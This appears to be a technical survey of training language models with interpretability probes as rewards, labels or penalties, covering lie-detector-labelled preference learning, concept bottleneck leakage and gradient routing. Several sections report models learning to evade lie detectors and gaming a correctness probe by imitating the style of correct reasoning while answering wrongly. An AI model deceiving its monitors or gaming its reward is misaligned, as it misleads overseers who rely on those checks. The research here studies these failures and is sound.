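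Reaching that end point takes time. In a toy model with one weight and no KL penalty, a rare behaviour with probability p and a reward advantage of Δ grows at a rate of about ηΔp², where η is the learning rate, and takes roughly 1/(ηΔp) units of training to become common. A lie that starts at one in 10,000 therefore takes a hundred times as long to become common as one that starts at one in a hundred. GRPO speeds this up by scaling rewards within each group, which magnifies a lone success, but the model still has to produce that success first. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post on a small arithmetic experiment, reports that the hacks were mostly lazy and obvious. The model almost never produced cleverer ones, so training had little chance to strengthen them.

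The standard update does not reward changes to the activations alone, but this doesn't make the model honest. How far the representations move as a side effect of training depends on the network and the task, and only experiments can measure it.

### Probes that read a frozen copy

Goodfire's method RLFR computes the reward without using the trained model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) have the model write text, run that text through a frozen copy of the original model, and apply their probes to the copy's activations. The reward then depends only on the text, so changes to the trained model's activations can affect it only by changing what the model writes. The second term of the gradient is therefore exactly zero, and standard training loses nothing by dropping it.

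A probe on a frozen copy is in effect a text classifier built from the old model's features. Drift in the new model can't mislead it, though text still can, as with any classifier. The design is also cheap to set up if the frozen model already has useful features. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar reward probes on a frozen language model, each judging an answer against one criterion at a time. Labeling the 500 responses used to fit and select the probes cost about $2.43.

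Prasad and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model states as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the claims in Gemma's answers using web search. They trained four probes on these labels. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a fresh prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes grade the retractions and the corrections.

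The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by a legibility score and a relevance score, both of which the original model gave by reading the text. An incoherent retraction therefore received a low reward even if its probe score was high. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every intervention.

After 360 steps of training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model alone, with no probe running, accounts for 10 of the 58 points, and the monitoring built around it accounts for the rest. Inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model writes it contributes 35 points by making later claims more accurate, and the interventions themselves contribute 13. The 35 points don't depend entirely on training, since Goodfire's article about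 the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting interventions already gained the untrained model 24.9 points.

The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from the model saying less, since it made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, and the model's scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, with a largest drop of two points on MMLU. The evaluation used much the same Gemini prompts and tools as the labelling, so an error that Gemini makes consistently could pass into the probes and then the model without being noticed in the results. However, the researchers also audited the labels by hand.

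The key test of the representations came after training, when the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen interventions fixed or retracted essentially the same shares of claims in both cases. The test used only one seed, and choosing the best of 32 depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't reveal a shift in all the scores together. Still, the result means that drift and any observer effect together did little damage to the ranking.

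They also ran the probe that flags false claims on the trained model. In validation before training, it had an AUROC of 0.94. On the trained model's own answers, without inserted interventions, 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it found 61% of the false claims. With inserted interventions, the figures were 85% and 56%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the AUROC, because they depend on a fixed threshold and include mistakes by the probe that locates the claims.

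Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour "turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't show this, because changing the representations could not have earned the model any reward. It does support the narrower but useful claim that, in this run, learning to write text that the probes rewarded did not spoil the probes as a side effect. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change the outcome, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

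### When lie-detector labels produce honest models

Reading a frozen model keeps the reward from drifting, but the model being trained can still learn which lies the detector misses. To study when this happens, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer conceals an incident recorded in the system's log.

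Their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, mostly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5% of the examples. They used it only to label the training data. The simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1, and chose between answers with probabilities that depended on these values:

P(truth preferred) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie)).

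An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie is preferred about 5% of the time according to the paper, although the formula gives 12% with these values. The labels were then used to train a model, either by DPO (direct preference optimisation) or by GRPO with a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

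When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of the lies in the data, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. With a detector that caught 95%, one GRPO-trained model lied only 8% of the time.

A simple calculation shows that the deceptive models had learned something about the detector. If a model lies without regard to which lies get caught, and the detector catches a share t of them, a lie earns on average

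2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

When t is above one third, this is less than the 1 that the truth earns. The reward model learned from noisy choices instead of these exact values, but the truth still wins most of those comparisons once t exceeds about 0.38. At t = 0.7, lying should have earned less reward than telling the truth unless training had found the kinds of lie that the detector misses. In line with this, a more powerful reward model, trained to predict the true reward of each answer, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

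DPO produced much more honest models than GRPO, with lies in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. Both methods used the same labels, but GRPO lets the model try new answers and learn which ones score well, while DPO learns only from fixed pairs. By the paper's figures of 5% and 73%, a model that lied as often as lies won in the data would lie 17% of the time with a detector that catches 82% of lies. The DPO model trained with such a detector lied 15% of the time. DPO's advantage seems to come mostly from failing to exploit the detector, and a method that optimised the same labels better might lose it.

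The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of around 70%, deception fell towards zero as the researchers increased the penalty's weight, β. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at β = 0.001 they all followed one stilted template that began with a note about "responding with caution". At a detection rate of around 90%, β made much less difference. For DPO, it made no significant difference.

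Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, so these results concern the text that the trained models wrote and don't show whether those models came to represent lies differently. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies went on to lie in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The labels recorded only whether the detector fired, so the model gained nothing by lowering a lie's score any further below the threshold, whereas a reward based on the raw score would keep favoring lower scores.

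Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and separate monitoring. They doubt that very large models will easily meet these conditions. Detectors improve with scale, but larger models should also need fewer examples to learn the remaining gaps, and developers tend to train reasoning models with ever weaker KL penalties.

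### A correctness probe that rewarded the look of correctness

A more severe failure appears in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course. It deserves less weight than published research, but it used a task where a program can check any solution exactly. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. After ordinary reinforcement learning with the checker, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the next answer would be correct.

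The probe worked well when it was used only to choose between finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the entire reward. When training started from the model already trained with the checker, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. When it started from an earlier version of the model, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

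The first run seemed to go well for about 30 steps before score and accuracy diverged, which roughly fits Zvi's account of late failure. The second run went wrong almost immediately. The model had learned to write reasoning in the style of a correct solution. The students counted stock features such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. At least three appeared in 15% of answers from the model trained with the checker, and in every answer from the model trained on the probe. One of these answers gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to reach 25, but that expression equals 84.

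No gradient passed through the probe, although the report attributes the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to it. The students read the score from a frozen copy of the model, reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, and used it as a numerical reward. So removing the gradient doesn't make a probe reward safe. Their KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default.

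Because the copy changed along with the model, the score could have risen because of changes in the text, in how the model represented it, or both. Running the final answers through the original model would separate these effects. If the original model's activations also gave the answers a score near 0.99, the change in text would explain the whole increase. The stock phrases suggest that the text caused most of the increase, but they don't rule out a change in the model's representations.

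Yeung and Ramaswamy report one sign of an internal change. Before training on the probe, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After training, adding the probe's direction at one of three strengths gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding the random direction. But with 97 test cases, the standard error of such a difference is about 6 points, and at the highest strength the probe's direction gave lower accuracy than the random one. This is weak evidence that training changed the direction's role.

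Keeping the checker in the reward prevented the collapse. When the students multiplied the checker's score by the probe's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the checker alone. This method needs a reliable checker, but people mostly want to use probe rewards on tasks that lack one.

Goodfire's model could earn its reward honestly by retracting doubtful claims, but a small model can't get much better at arithmetic by being more careful about what it says. The Countdown probe was also trained on solutions in which style and correctness were correlated, and nothing in the reward preserved that correlation. The two projects differ in too many other ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

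### Preference labels and penalties on one model

Wehner and Fritz compared preference labels with a gradient penalty, both on a version of the small model Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They asked the model to respond to toxic online comments and used a separate RoBERTa-based classifier to label its responses as toxic or not. They trained each linear probe on 500 responses labelled by the classifier, using the average layer 20 activation over each response as input.

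For the preference runs, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers scored the responses for toxicity with the text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic of each five to the most toxic. For the penalty runs, they trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, with the gradient passing through the probe. A control run used the same comments without the penalty.

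| Training | Probe's role | Toxic responses | AUROC: probes used in training | AUROC: held-out probes | AUROC: fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None (text classifier judges) | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO | One probe judges | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO | Ten probes judge | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning | None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning | Penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
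| Fine-tuning | Penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22 to 23% of the time. All the preference runs lowered that share, and toxicity was easier for probes to read after training on probe labels than after training on classifier labels. Relative to the classifier run, which served as the control, the observer effect on a fresh probe was +0.156 after training with one probe and +0.222 after training with ten. The penalty had little effect. With one probe, the frozen probe lost 0.032 relative to the control and a fresh probe gained 0.015.

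In every run, the original model wrote all the responses and the probe or classifier scored them before DPO began, so the training algorithm received only pairs of texts. This counts against Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that DPO preserves the features that probes read because the model has to tell chosen responses from rejected ones on the basis of probe scores. They say the model has no access to the representations behind the judgments when the classifier is the judge, but the same is true when a probe is the judge. Wherever the probe and the classifier picked the same pair, the training examples were identical, so the difference between their runs has to come from the pairs on which they disagreed, or from the way the researchers measured it.

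A modified version of their explanation could still be right. A probe's labels separate responses along a direction the model already has, so DPO may be able to learn the preference by making more use of that direction. The classifier's labels may depend on features that the model doesn't represent so simply, and learning to match those labels could require more reorganisation. The experiment doesn't test this.

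These measurements should be interpreted with caution. After training with the classifier, a fresh probe scored 0.770, but held-out probes fitted before training scored 0.866. A linear probe could therefore still read the information well enough to score at least 0.866, and the fresh probe did not recover all of it. Too few examples may be part of the reason. If the fresh probe was also trained on 500 of the model's own responses, only about 55 of them would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training with the classifier.

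The classifier also supplied the labels for measuring AUROC in all the runs. A model trained against the classifier may mostly produce responses that the classifier scores as borderline, and these are harder for any probe to separate. Chance could also matter, since the paper reports noisy results from a single seed. On 100 responses, 11 of them toxic, an AUROC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

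The held-out probes are less independent than the paper suggests. It treats the average cosine of 0.25 between separately fitted probes as a sign of diversity, but random directions in a space with over a thousand dimensions would usually have a cosine of about 0.03 or less in magnitude. The probes also shared a layer, a design and a source of labels, so a high held-out score doesn't rule out a failure common to all of them.

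The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of passing a gradient through the probe. The preference runs trained on the model's own responses and rewarded less toxic ones. The penalty runs trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising the activations that went with them, so the penalty opposed the main loss. The probe scored one average activation per batch, so a small shift in all activations could lower the score without changing how the probe ranked texts by toxicity. This fits Wehner and Fritz's observation that the ranking mostly survived. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger didn't reliably reduce toxicity.

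A fairer test of the preference result would score the same labelled texts with every finished model, fit every fresh probe on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, and repeat each run with several seeds. It could also train one model on the probe's choices and another on the classifier's, using only the pairs of comments where the two disagree. Training on those pairs should widen the gap in AUROC if the labels caused it, and the gap should largely disappear if it came from how it was measured.

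## Objectives that train a model to be decodable

A decodability objective aims to make content easier for a probe to read, rather than to change behaviour as a probe penalty or reward does. A higher probe score after training is therefore expected, but harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the content all along, or training may have added a copy that only the probe uses, possibly in place of something else.

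### Present, used and exclusive

A high decoding score may not distinguish between three properties. Content is present in some activations if a newly trained probe can recover it from them. The model uses the content if changing it in those activations changes the model's later computation. A unit (a single activation entry or direction) is exclusive to the content if it carries only that content.

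Suppose a unit takes the value

u = 2 · French + formal,

where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the text and 0 if it isn't. A probe with its threshold at 1.5 identifies French text without error, so that content is present. If no later layer reads u, the model doesn't use it. And even if later layers do read it, the unit isn't exclusive to French, because its value also reveals whether the text is formal. A developer who labelled this unit "French" and set it to zero would delete the formality signal too.

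### Training readable heads alongside the model

Dingeto, in whose small models the old probes fell to chance accuracy within 1,500 steps, developed a decodability objective called RECAP. It grew out of a problem with natural-language autoencoders, which pair a verbaliser that describes an activation in words with a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, users take the description to be faithful. Dingeto tested a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B by reversing one specific claim in a description at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, but the reconstruction score clearly depended more on the gist of a description than on its details.

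Training the verbaliser differently didn't help, so RECAP trains the model instead. The developer picks a layer and some content whose true value is known, attaches linear classifiers called heads to that layer, and trains everything together on

L = L_LM(θ) + w · L_head(φ; h(θ), y).

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, θ the model's weights, φ the heads' weights, y the true content and w the strength of the new term. Gradients from the heads flow into the model, so each update also makes the content easier for the heads to read. Gradient reversal uses the same setup but flips the sign of the gradient that the heads pass to the model. After training, the developer discards the heads and measures decodability with new probes.

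Dingeto first trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 stories built from templates. In one set, each story names a person, a place and an object before the position where the heads read, and an activity and an ending after it. In all five runs, fresh probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads recovered nothing about words after that position, so they weren't producing the answers by themselves.

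The larger test continued training Pythia-160M for 500 million tokens, with heads at layer 6. The heads had to identify which of K common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens and which one stood eight positions back. The labels come from the text. With K = 64, fresh probes for word presence reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control run on the same data in the same order. The observer effect on a fresh probe is therefore about +0.2. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.034.

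With 512 words, the first version of the loss failed, because the heads' loss fell but fresh probes could read nothing new. As with Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial probes, the training score did not predict what a new probe would find. Most of the words are rare, and a head that always gives a word with a base rate of 2% a probability of 2% has a loss of 0.098 nats, so reading the activations can reduce the loss only slightly. Counting present and absent cases equally raises the loss of the best constant guess to 0.69 nats. Dingeto reweighted the loss in roughly this way, and fresh probes then reached 0.97 to 0.99.

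### How rewarding reconstruction empties a state

RECAP takes its targets from outside the model. Dingeto also tried an objective without outside targets, which rewards the model for keeping its activations close to their own reconstruction. In the small story models, this made the chosen content harder to decode at every strength tested, while the models predicted text as well as before. Fresh probes lost accuracy too. An affine map can repair a stale probe, but no map can repair this failure because the activations no longer hold the lost information.

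An example with a two-dimensional state shows why. Take the four states (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first coordinate carries property A and the second carries property B. The reader can pass on only one number, and it loses least by passing on the coordinate that varies most. It therefore rebuilds every state (x, y) as (x, 0), and the loss is

‖(x, y) − (x, 0)‖² = y².

The model can lower this loss only by shrinking y. The gradient is 2y, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 0.8. After ten steps y is ±0.11, and after twenty it is ±0.01.

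In exact arithmetic, a fresh probe could still read B from the sign of y. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so suppose the second coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 that training can't remove. A fresh probe for B then has an AUROC of 0.998 at the start, 0.62 after ten steps and 0.51 after twenty. Property A stays perfectly readable throughout. The average state now matches its reconstruction almost exactly, because it contains only what the reader could already pass on before training.

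A head trained with outside labels for B would have the opposite effect. Its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s·v·y)), where s is +1 or −1 depending on B and v is the head's positive weight. This loss falls as y moves away from zero in the correct direction, so training spreads the two groups apart. If the model needed B for its task, the task loss would also counteract the shrinking. The unchanged predictions in Dingeto's runs suggest that the models didn't need the lost content at that point in the network.

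### Whether RECAP's content was used or added

RECAP adds a copy of the content to the activations, but the evidence suggests that the model hardly uses it. Researchers often test for use by patching, which means running the model on one input and replacing some of its activations with those from another. Dingeto reports that patching the layer the heads read barely changed behaviour, by about 0.003, and concludes that RECAP certifies what an activation stores, not what the model uses. The test that reverses claims in a description doesn't show use either, because it measures changes in the reconstruction rather than in the model's behaviour.

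This is plausible because later layers in a transformer can still attend to a word's own position. The heads predict whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens, so a summary at the current token may help them without helping the model.

The results of further training also suggest that the model did not depend on the added content to predict text. When Dingeto dropped the heads and fine-tuned on ordinary text, a fresh probe's AUROC for one group of words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 by step 2,000, close to the control's 0.770. Accuracy at naming the word eight positions back fell from 99% to 17%. Text from the original training distribution had the same effect. If predicting text had depended on the added content, the language-modelling loss should have helped to preserve it. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step kept accuracy on the word eight positions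 back at 89%, so that loss must continue for the content to stay readable, but it isn't needed at every step.

Training with 512 words and the reweighted loss raised the language-modelling loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. This makes the model's perplexity, its effective number of choices per token, 15 to 22% higher, so the model probably lost something useful. But that run also gave the heads ten times as much weight as the 64-word run, which raised the loss less, so the increase may come from the weight as much as from the number of words. In the story models, making some content decodable lowered the decodability of other content from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. In Pythia-160M, the words Dingeto checked showed no such drop.

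### Tests of use

Amnesic probing, the removal test from the first section, checks whether a model's behaviour changes once the content is gone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the content was unused, because the model may have a redundant copy or another way to reach the same answer.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example with Mamba-130M, a language model that is not a transformer. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, patching the whole activation at one late layer recovered 97.5% of the difference between the right and wrong outputs, so that activation was nearly sufficient for the answer. Yet removing the probe's direction had little effect, as did removing up to 32 of the directions in which activations varied most. Someone who tested only the probe's direction might have concluded that the model did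 not use a state its answer depended on.

When removing the dimensions a probe relies on has no effect, comparing the result with the removal of random dimensions makes it more informative. In small transformers that process bracket sequences, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that removing the two, four or eight dimensions a probe relied on had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy. The small effect therefore can't be explained by removing too few dimensions to matter.

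Positive evidence of use comes from changing the content and getting the predicted change in output. Swapping an entire activation is too blunt for this, since it changes everything else as well. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps only the component that a probe reads:

h′ = h + (ŵ · h_other − ŵ · h) · ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. In multiple-choice questions, swapping the component for "this option is correct" worked much better when it followed the option's letter than when it followed the option's content. So the swap also revealed what the component was attached to. For RECAP, the equivalent would be to swap the readable component between two texts, in both the trained model and the control, and check whether the probabilities of related words shift more than they do along random directions.

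### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models try to guarantee use through their architecture. The model computes one unit for each named concept, such as a bird's wing colour, and a final head predicts the answer from these units alone. In joint training, the loss is

λ · L_concept + L_task,

where L_concept compares each unit with its label and λ sets how much those labels count. Since the head has no other input, everything it knows about a picture must come through the units. But nothing in this loss makes a unit exclusive to its concept. When units carry information beyond their labels, researchers call it leakage.

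Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained two units to detect handwritten fours and fives, using only pictures of other digits. The correct labels were therefore the same for every picture and couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a network that received only the two units' outputs distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The units leaked this information even though they had finished training before the odd-even task was introduced. This happened because a unit's confidence reflects how much a digit resembles a four, and some digits resemble a four more than others.

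Joint training encourages the units to leak information beyond their labels. In another of their tasks, a model had to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but only two of the quantities had labelled units. The true labels for those two allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because they disagree half the time and the third quantity then decides the answer. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its units predicted the third quantity with an AUROC of about 0.75.

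The joint loss rewards this leakage. Suppose a clean unit always gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.051 nats. A leaky unit gives the correct label 0.95 when the third quantity is positive and 0.75 otherwise. It still classifies every case correctly, but its average loss is 0.118 higher. The head can then use the leaked information to answer correctly in the half of cases where it had to guess, which lowers its average loss by ½ · ln 2 = 0.347. Leakage therefore lowers the joint loss whenever λ is below 2.9. Raising λ mostly makes the code subtler. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, leakage lowers the joint loss until λ reaches about 65, provided the head can distinguish the two values.

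### Measuring leakage

The leaky unit in this example has a concept accuracy of 100%, so accuracy can't expose it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure instead how much more each unit ĉᵢ reveals about the answer y than its true label cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the three-quantity task, knowing a true label removes 19% of that uncertainty and knowing the leaky unit's value removes 50%, so the unit's score is 0.31. A companion score, ICL, makes the same comparison for the information units carry about each other.

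The researchers checked these scores with an intervention that replaced every predicted concept with its true value. They then measured how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concept labels. Two models trained on simple 3D shapes had perfect concept and task accuracy. After the intervention, one had no shortfall and the other fell short by 67 points, because its head depended on information that the true concept labels don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues treat a shortfall as proof of leakage, but they don't rule out leakage when there is no shortfall.

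They also found that removing some concepts from the labelled set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and that using a linear head for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never eliminated it, which is what the calculation with 0.95 and 0.94 would suggest.

CTL measures each unit separately, so it can miss information encoded across several units. If small variations in one unit encode a random-looking bit and those in another encode that bit combined with the answer, neither unit alone reveals anything extra, but a head that reads both can recover the answer. Units can also score well on exclusivity, with a low CTL, because the model bypasses them when predicting the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an energy-based model, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, and explains that the energy-based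 model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. This measure doesn't depend on how information is encoded, so it detects codes spread over many units, but only if the leaked information raises the model's accuracy above that predictor's.

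### Removing leakage

One remedy is to let the model carry the extra information outside the labelled units. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists several versions, including unlabelled units and side channels that take the input directly to the answer. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled unit for the missing third quantity, that unit didn't reliably learn it, and the labelled units stayed impure. Side channels also weaken the guarantee that the head uses the concepts, since it may rely on the channels instead. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a bypass as a form of leakage, but notes that forcing all predictions through the concepts can seriously harm performance.

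A stricter remedy trains the concept units and the head separately and passes only yes-or-no values to the head. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores near zero for such models. However, many yes-or-no units together can describe an input in detail, even if each carries only its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless random concepts already captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

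*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) penalises leakage directly. For a label with two values, the targets are +3 and −3, and the loss includes the squared distance between each unit and its target. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. Without noise, a head could read very small deviations from the target, such as the gap between 0.95 and 0.94. Like the collapse in Dingeto's experiment, the penalty shrinks all variation that the target doesn't contain, but here the shrinkage is intended.

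The table shows task accuracy and how much the units reveal about selected facts outside the concept labels, as a share of the initial uncertainty. MPI3D and Shapes3D are sets of pictures of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

| Training | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | Shapes3D: leakage | Shapes3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
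| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak leakage penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Strong leakage penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The strong penalty made the models trained on simple objects much worse at the task because their concept labels contain little information about shape, and most of the original accuracy had come from leakage. On CIFAR-10 photographs, even the strong penalty removed almost none of the leakage.

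The weak penalty on Shapes3D shows how a leakage test can mislead. Measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with 30% under the strong penalty, so the units must still have carried the shape. The leakage score did not reflect this because it covered only the colours of the floor and the wall.

Exclusivity is a claim that nothing else is there, so a probe can refute it but can't establish it. The penalty used by Almudévar and colleagues offers a way to do better. With noise of standard deviation 1, the information that all the units together carry about the input beyond their labels is at most

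½ · average of Σⱼ (zⱼ − targetⱼ)² nats,

where zⱼ is unit j's value before the noise. This limit covers every kind of content and codes spread over several units, as long as the noise stays on whenever the model runs. Telling the four shapes in Shapes3D apart takes up to ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If the average sum of squared deviations on new pictures were 0.02, the units could carry at most 0.01 nats of extra information, far too little to identify the shape.

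### A bottleneck in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, bring this approach to a much larger system. Their company, Guide Labs, built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with a concept layer just before its output. The score of each possible output token y is a sum,

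ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't explain. Changing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly the amount the formula gives, so this architecture establishes use at the output layer without a separate test. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller versions, the share of the prediction that passed through concepts rose with the amount of compute.

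The labels can be incomplete even when the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues describe a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The formula would correctly predict the effect of turning the unit down, but someone relying on the label would misunderstand why it happened.

The size of the library makes this harder to rule out. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that in an ordinary bottleneck for classifying images, enough random concepts preserve accuracy with high probability, and that the number needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of the image's representation. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a tree, so that each decision uses only a few of them and random ones are less likely to suffice. The proof doesn't cover Steerling-8B, but its 33,000 concepts far outnumber the few thousand entries typical of an activation vector in a model that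 size. Good predictions through the concept layer are therefore weak evidence that the labels' meanings matter. A direct check would be to train a small version with the concept labels shuffled among texts and measure how much performance remains, since that part can't depend on what the labels mean.

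## Constraints that assign a capability to chosen components

Concept bottlenecks, which fix what each unit should mean, risk letting other information leak into those units. A localisation constraint instead fixes where a capability should sit, and some of the capability may end up elsewhere. A developer who deletes the chosen components may then leave part of the capability in the model, and one who monitors them may miss some of its use.

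### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can update every weight that affected the model's output. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets developers choose which weights each example can update.

For training example i, let g(v) be the gradient that reaches some value v inside the network. Backpropagation starts with g(L) = 1 at the loss L and works backwards by

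g(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over every value u that the network computes directly from v. The numbers αᵢ form the mask. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection for that example only, and the forward computation stays the same. For a layer with activations h, a developer can do this by replacing h with

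mᵢ ⊙ h + (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ sg(h),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, sg is the stop-gradient, and mᵢ has a 1 for each entry that may pass on a gradient from example i and a 0 for every other entry.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token whose output weights lined up best with that entry, and adding a number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California. Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento also ranked high, although the researchers had not routed those words. A California detector based on this entry would therefore also pick up other places.

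To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers, route the unwanted material to them during training, and then delete them. On chosen tokens, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that these neurons learn little or even unlearn. After the deletion, they train the model on other text for a few steps to repair the general damage. They first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, using children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland.

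### Absorption

Removing unwanted examples from the data works well when developers have labelled all of them. *Gradient Routing* claims that routing works better when some are unlabelled, because of an effect it calls absorption. Routing the labelled examples builds useful features in the marked component. Those features also respond to related unlabelled examples and reduce the model's error on them, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

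A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a capability is a number that has to reach 1. The marked component supplies m, the rest of the network supplies u, and the loss is ½(1 − m − u)². Labelled examples update only m, while unlabelled ones update both equally. If a share q of the examples have labels and they arrive in random order, u grows 1 − q times as fast as m, and training ends with

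u = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

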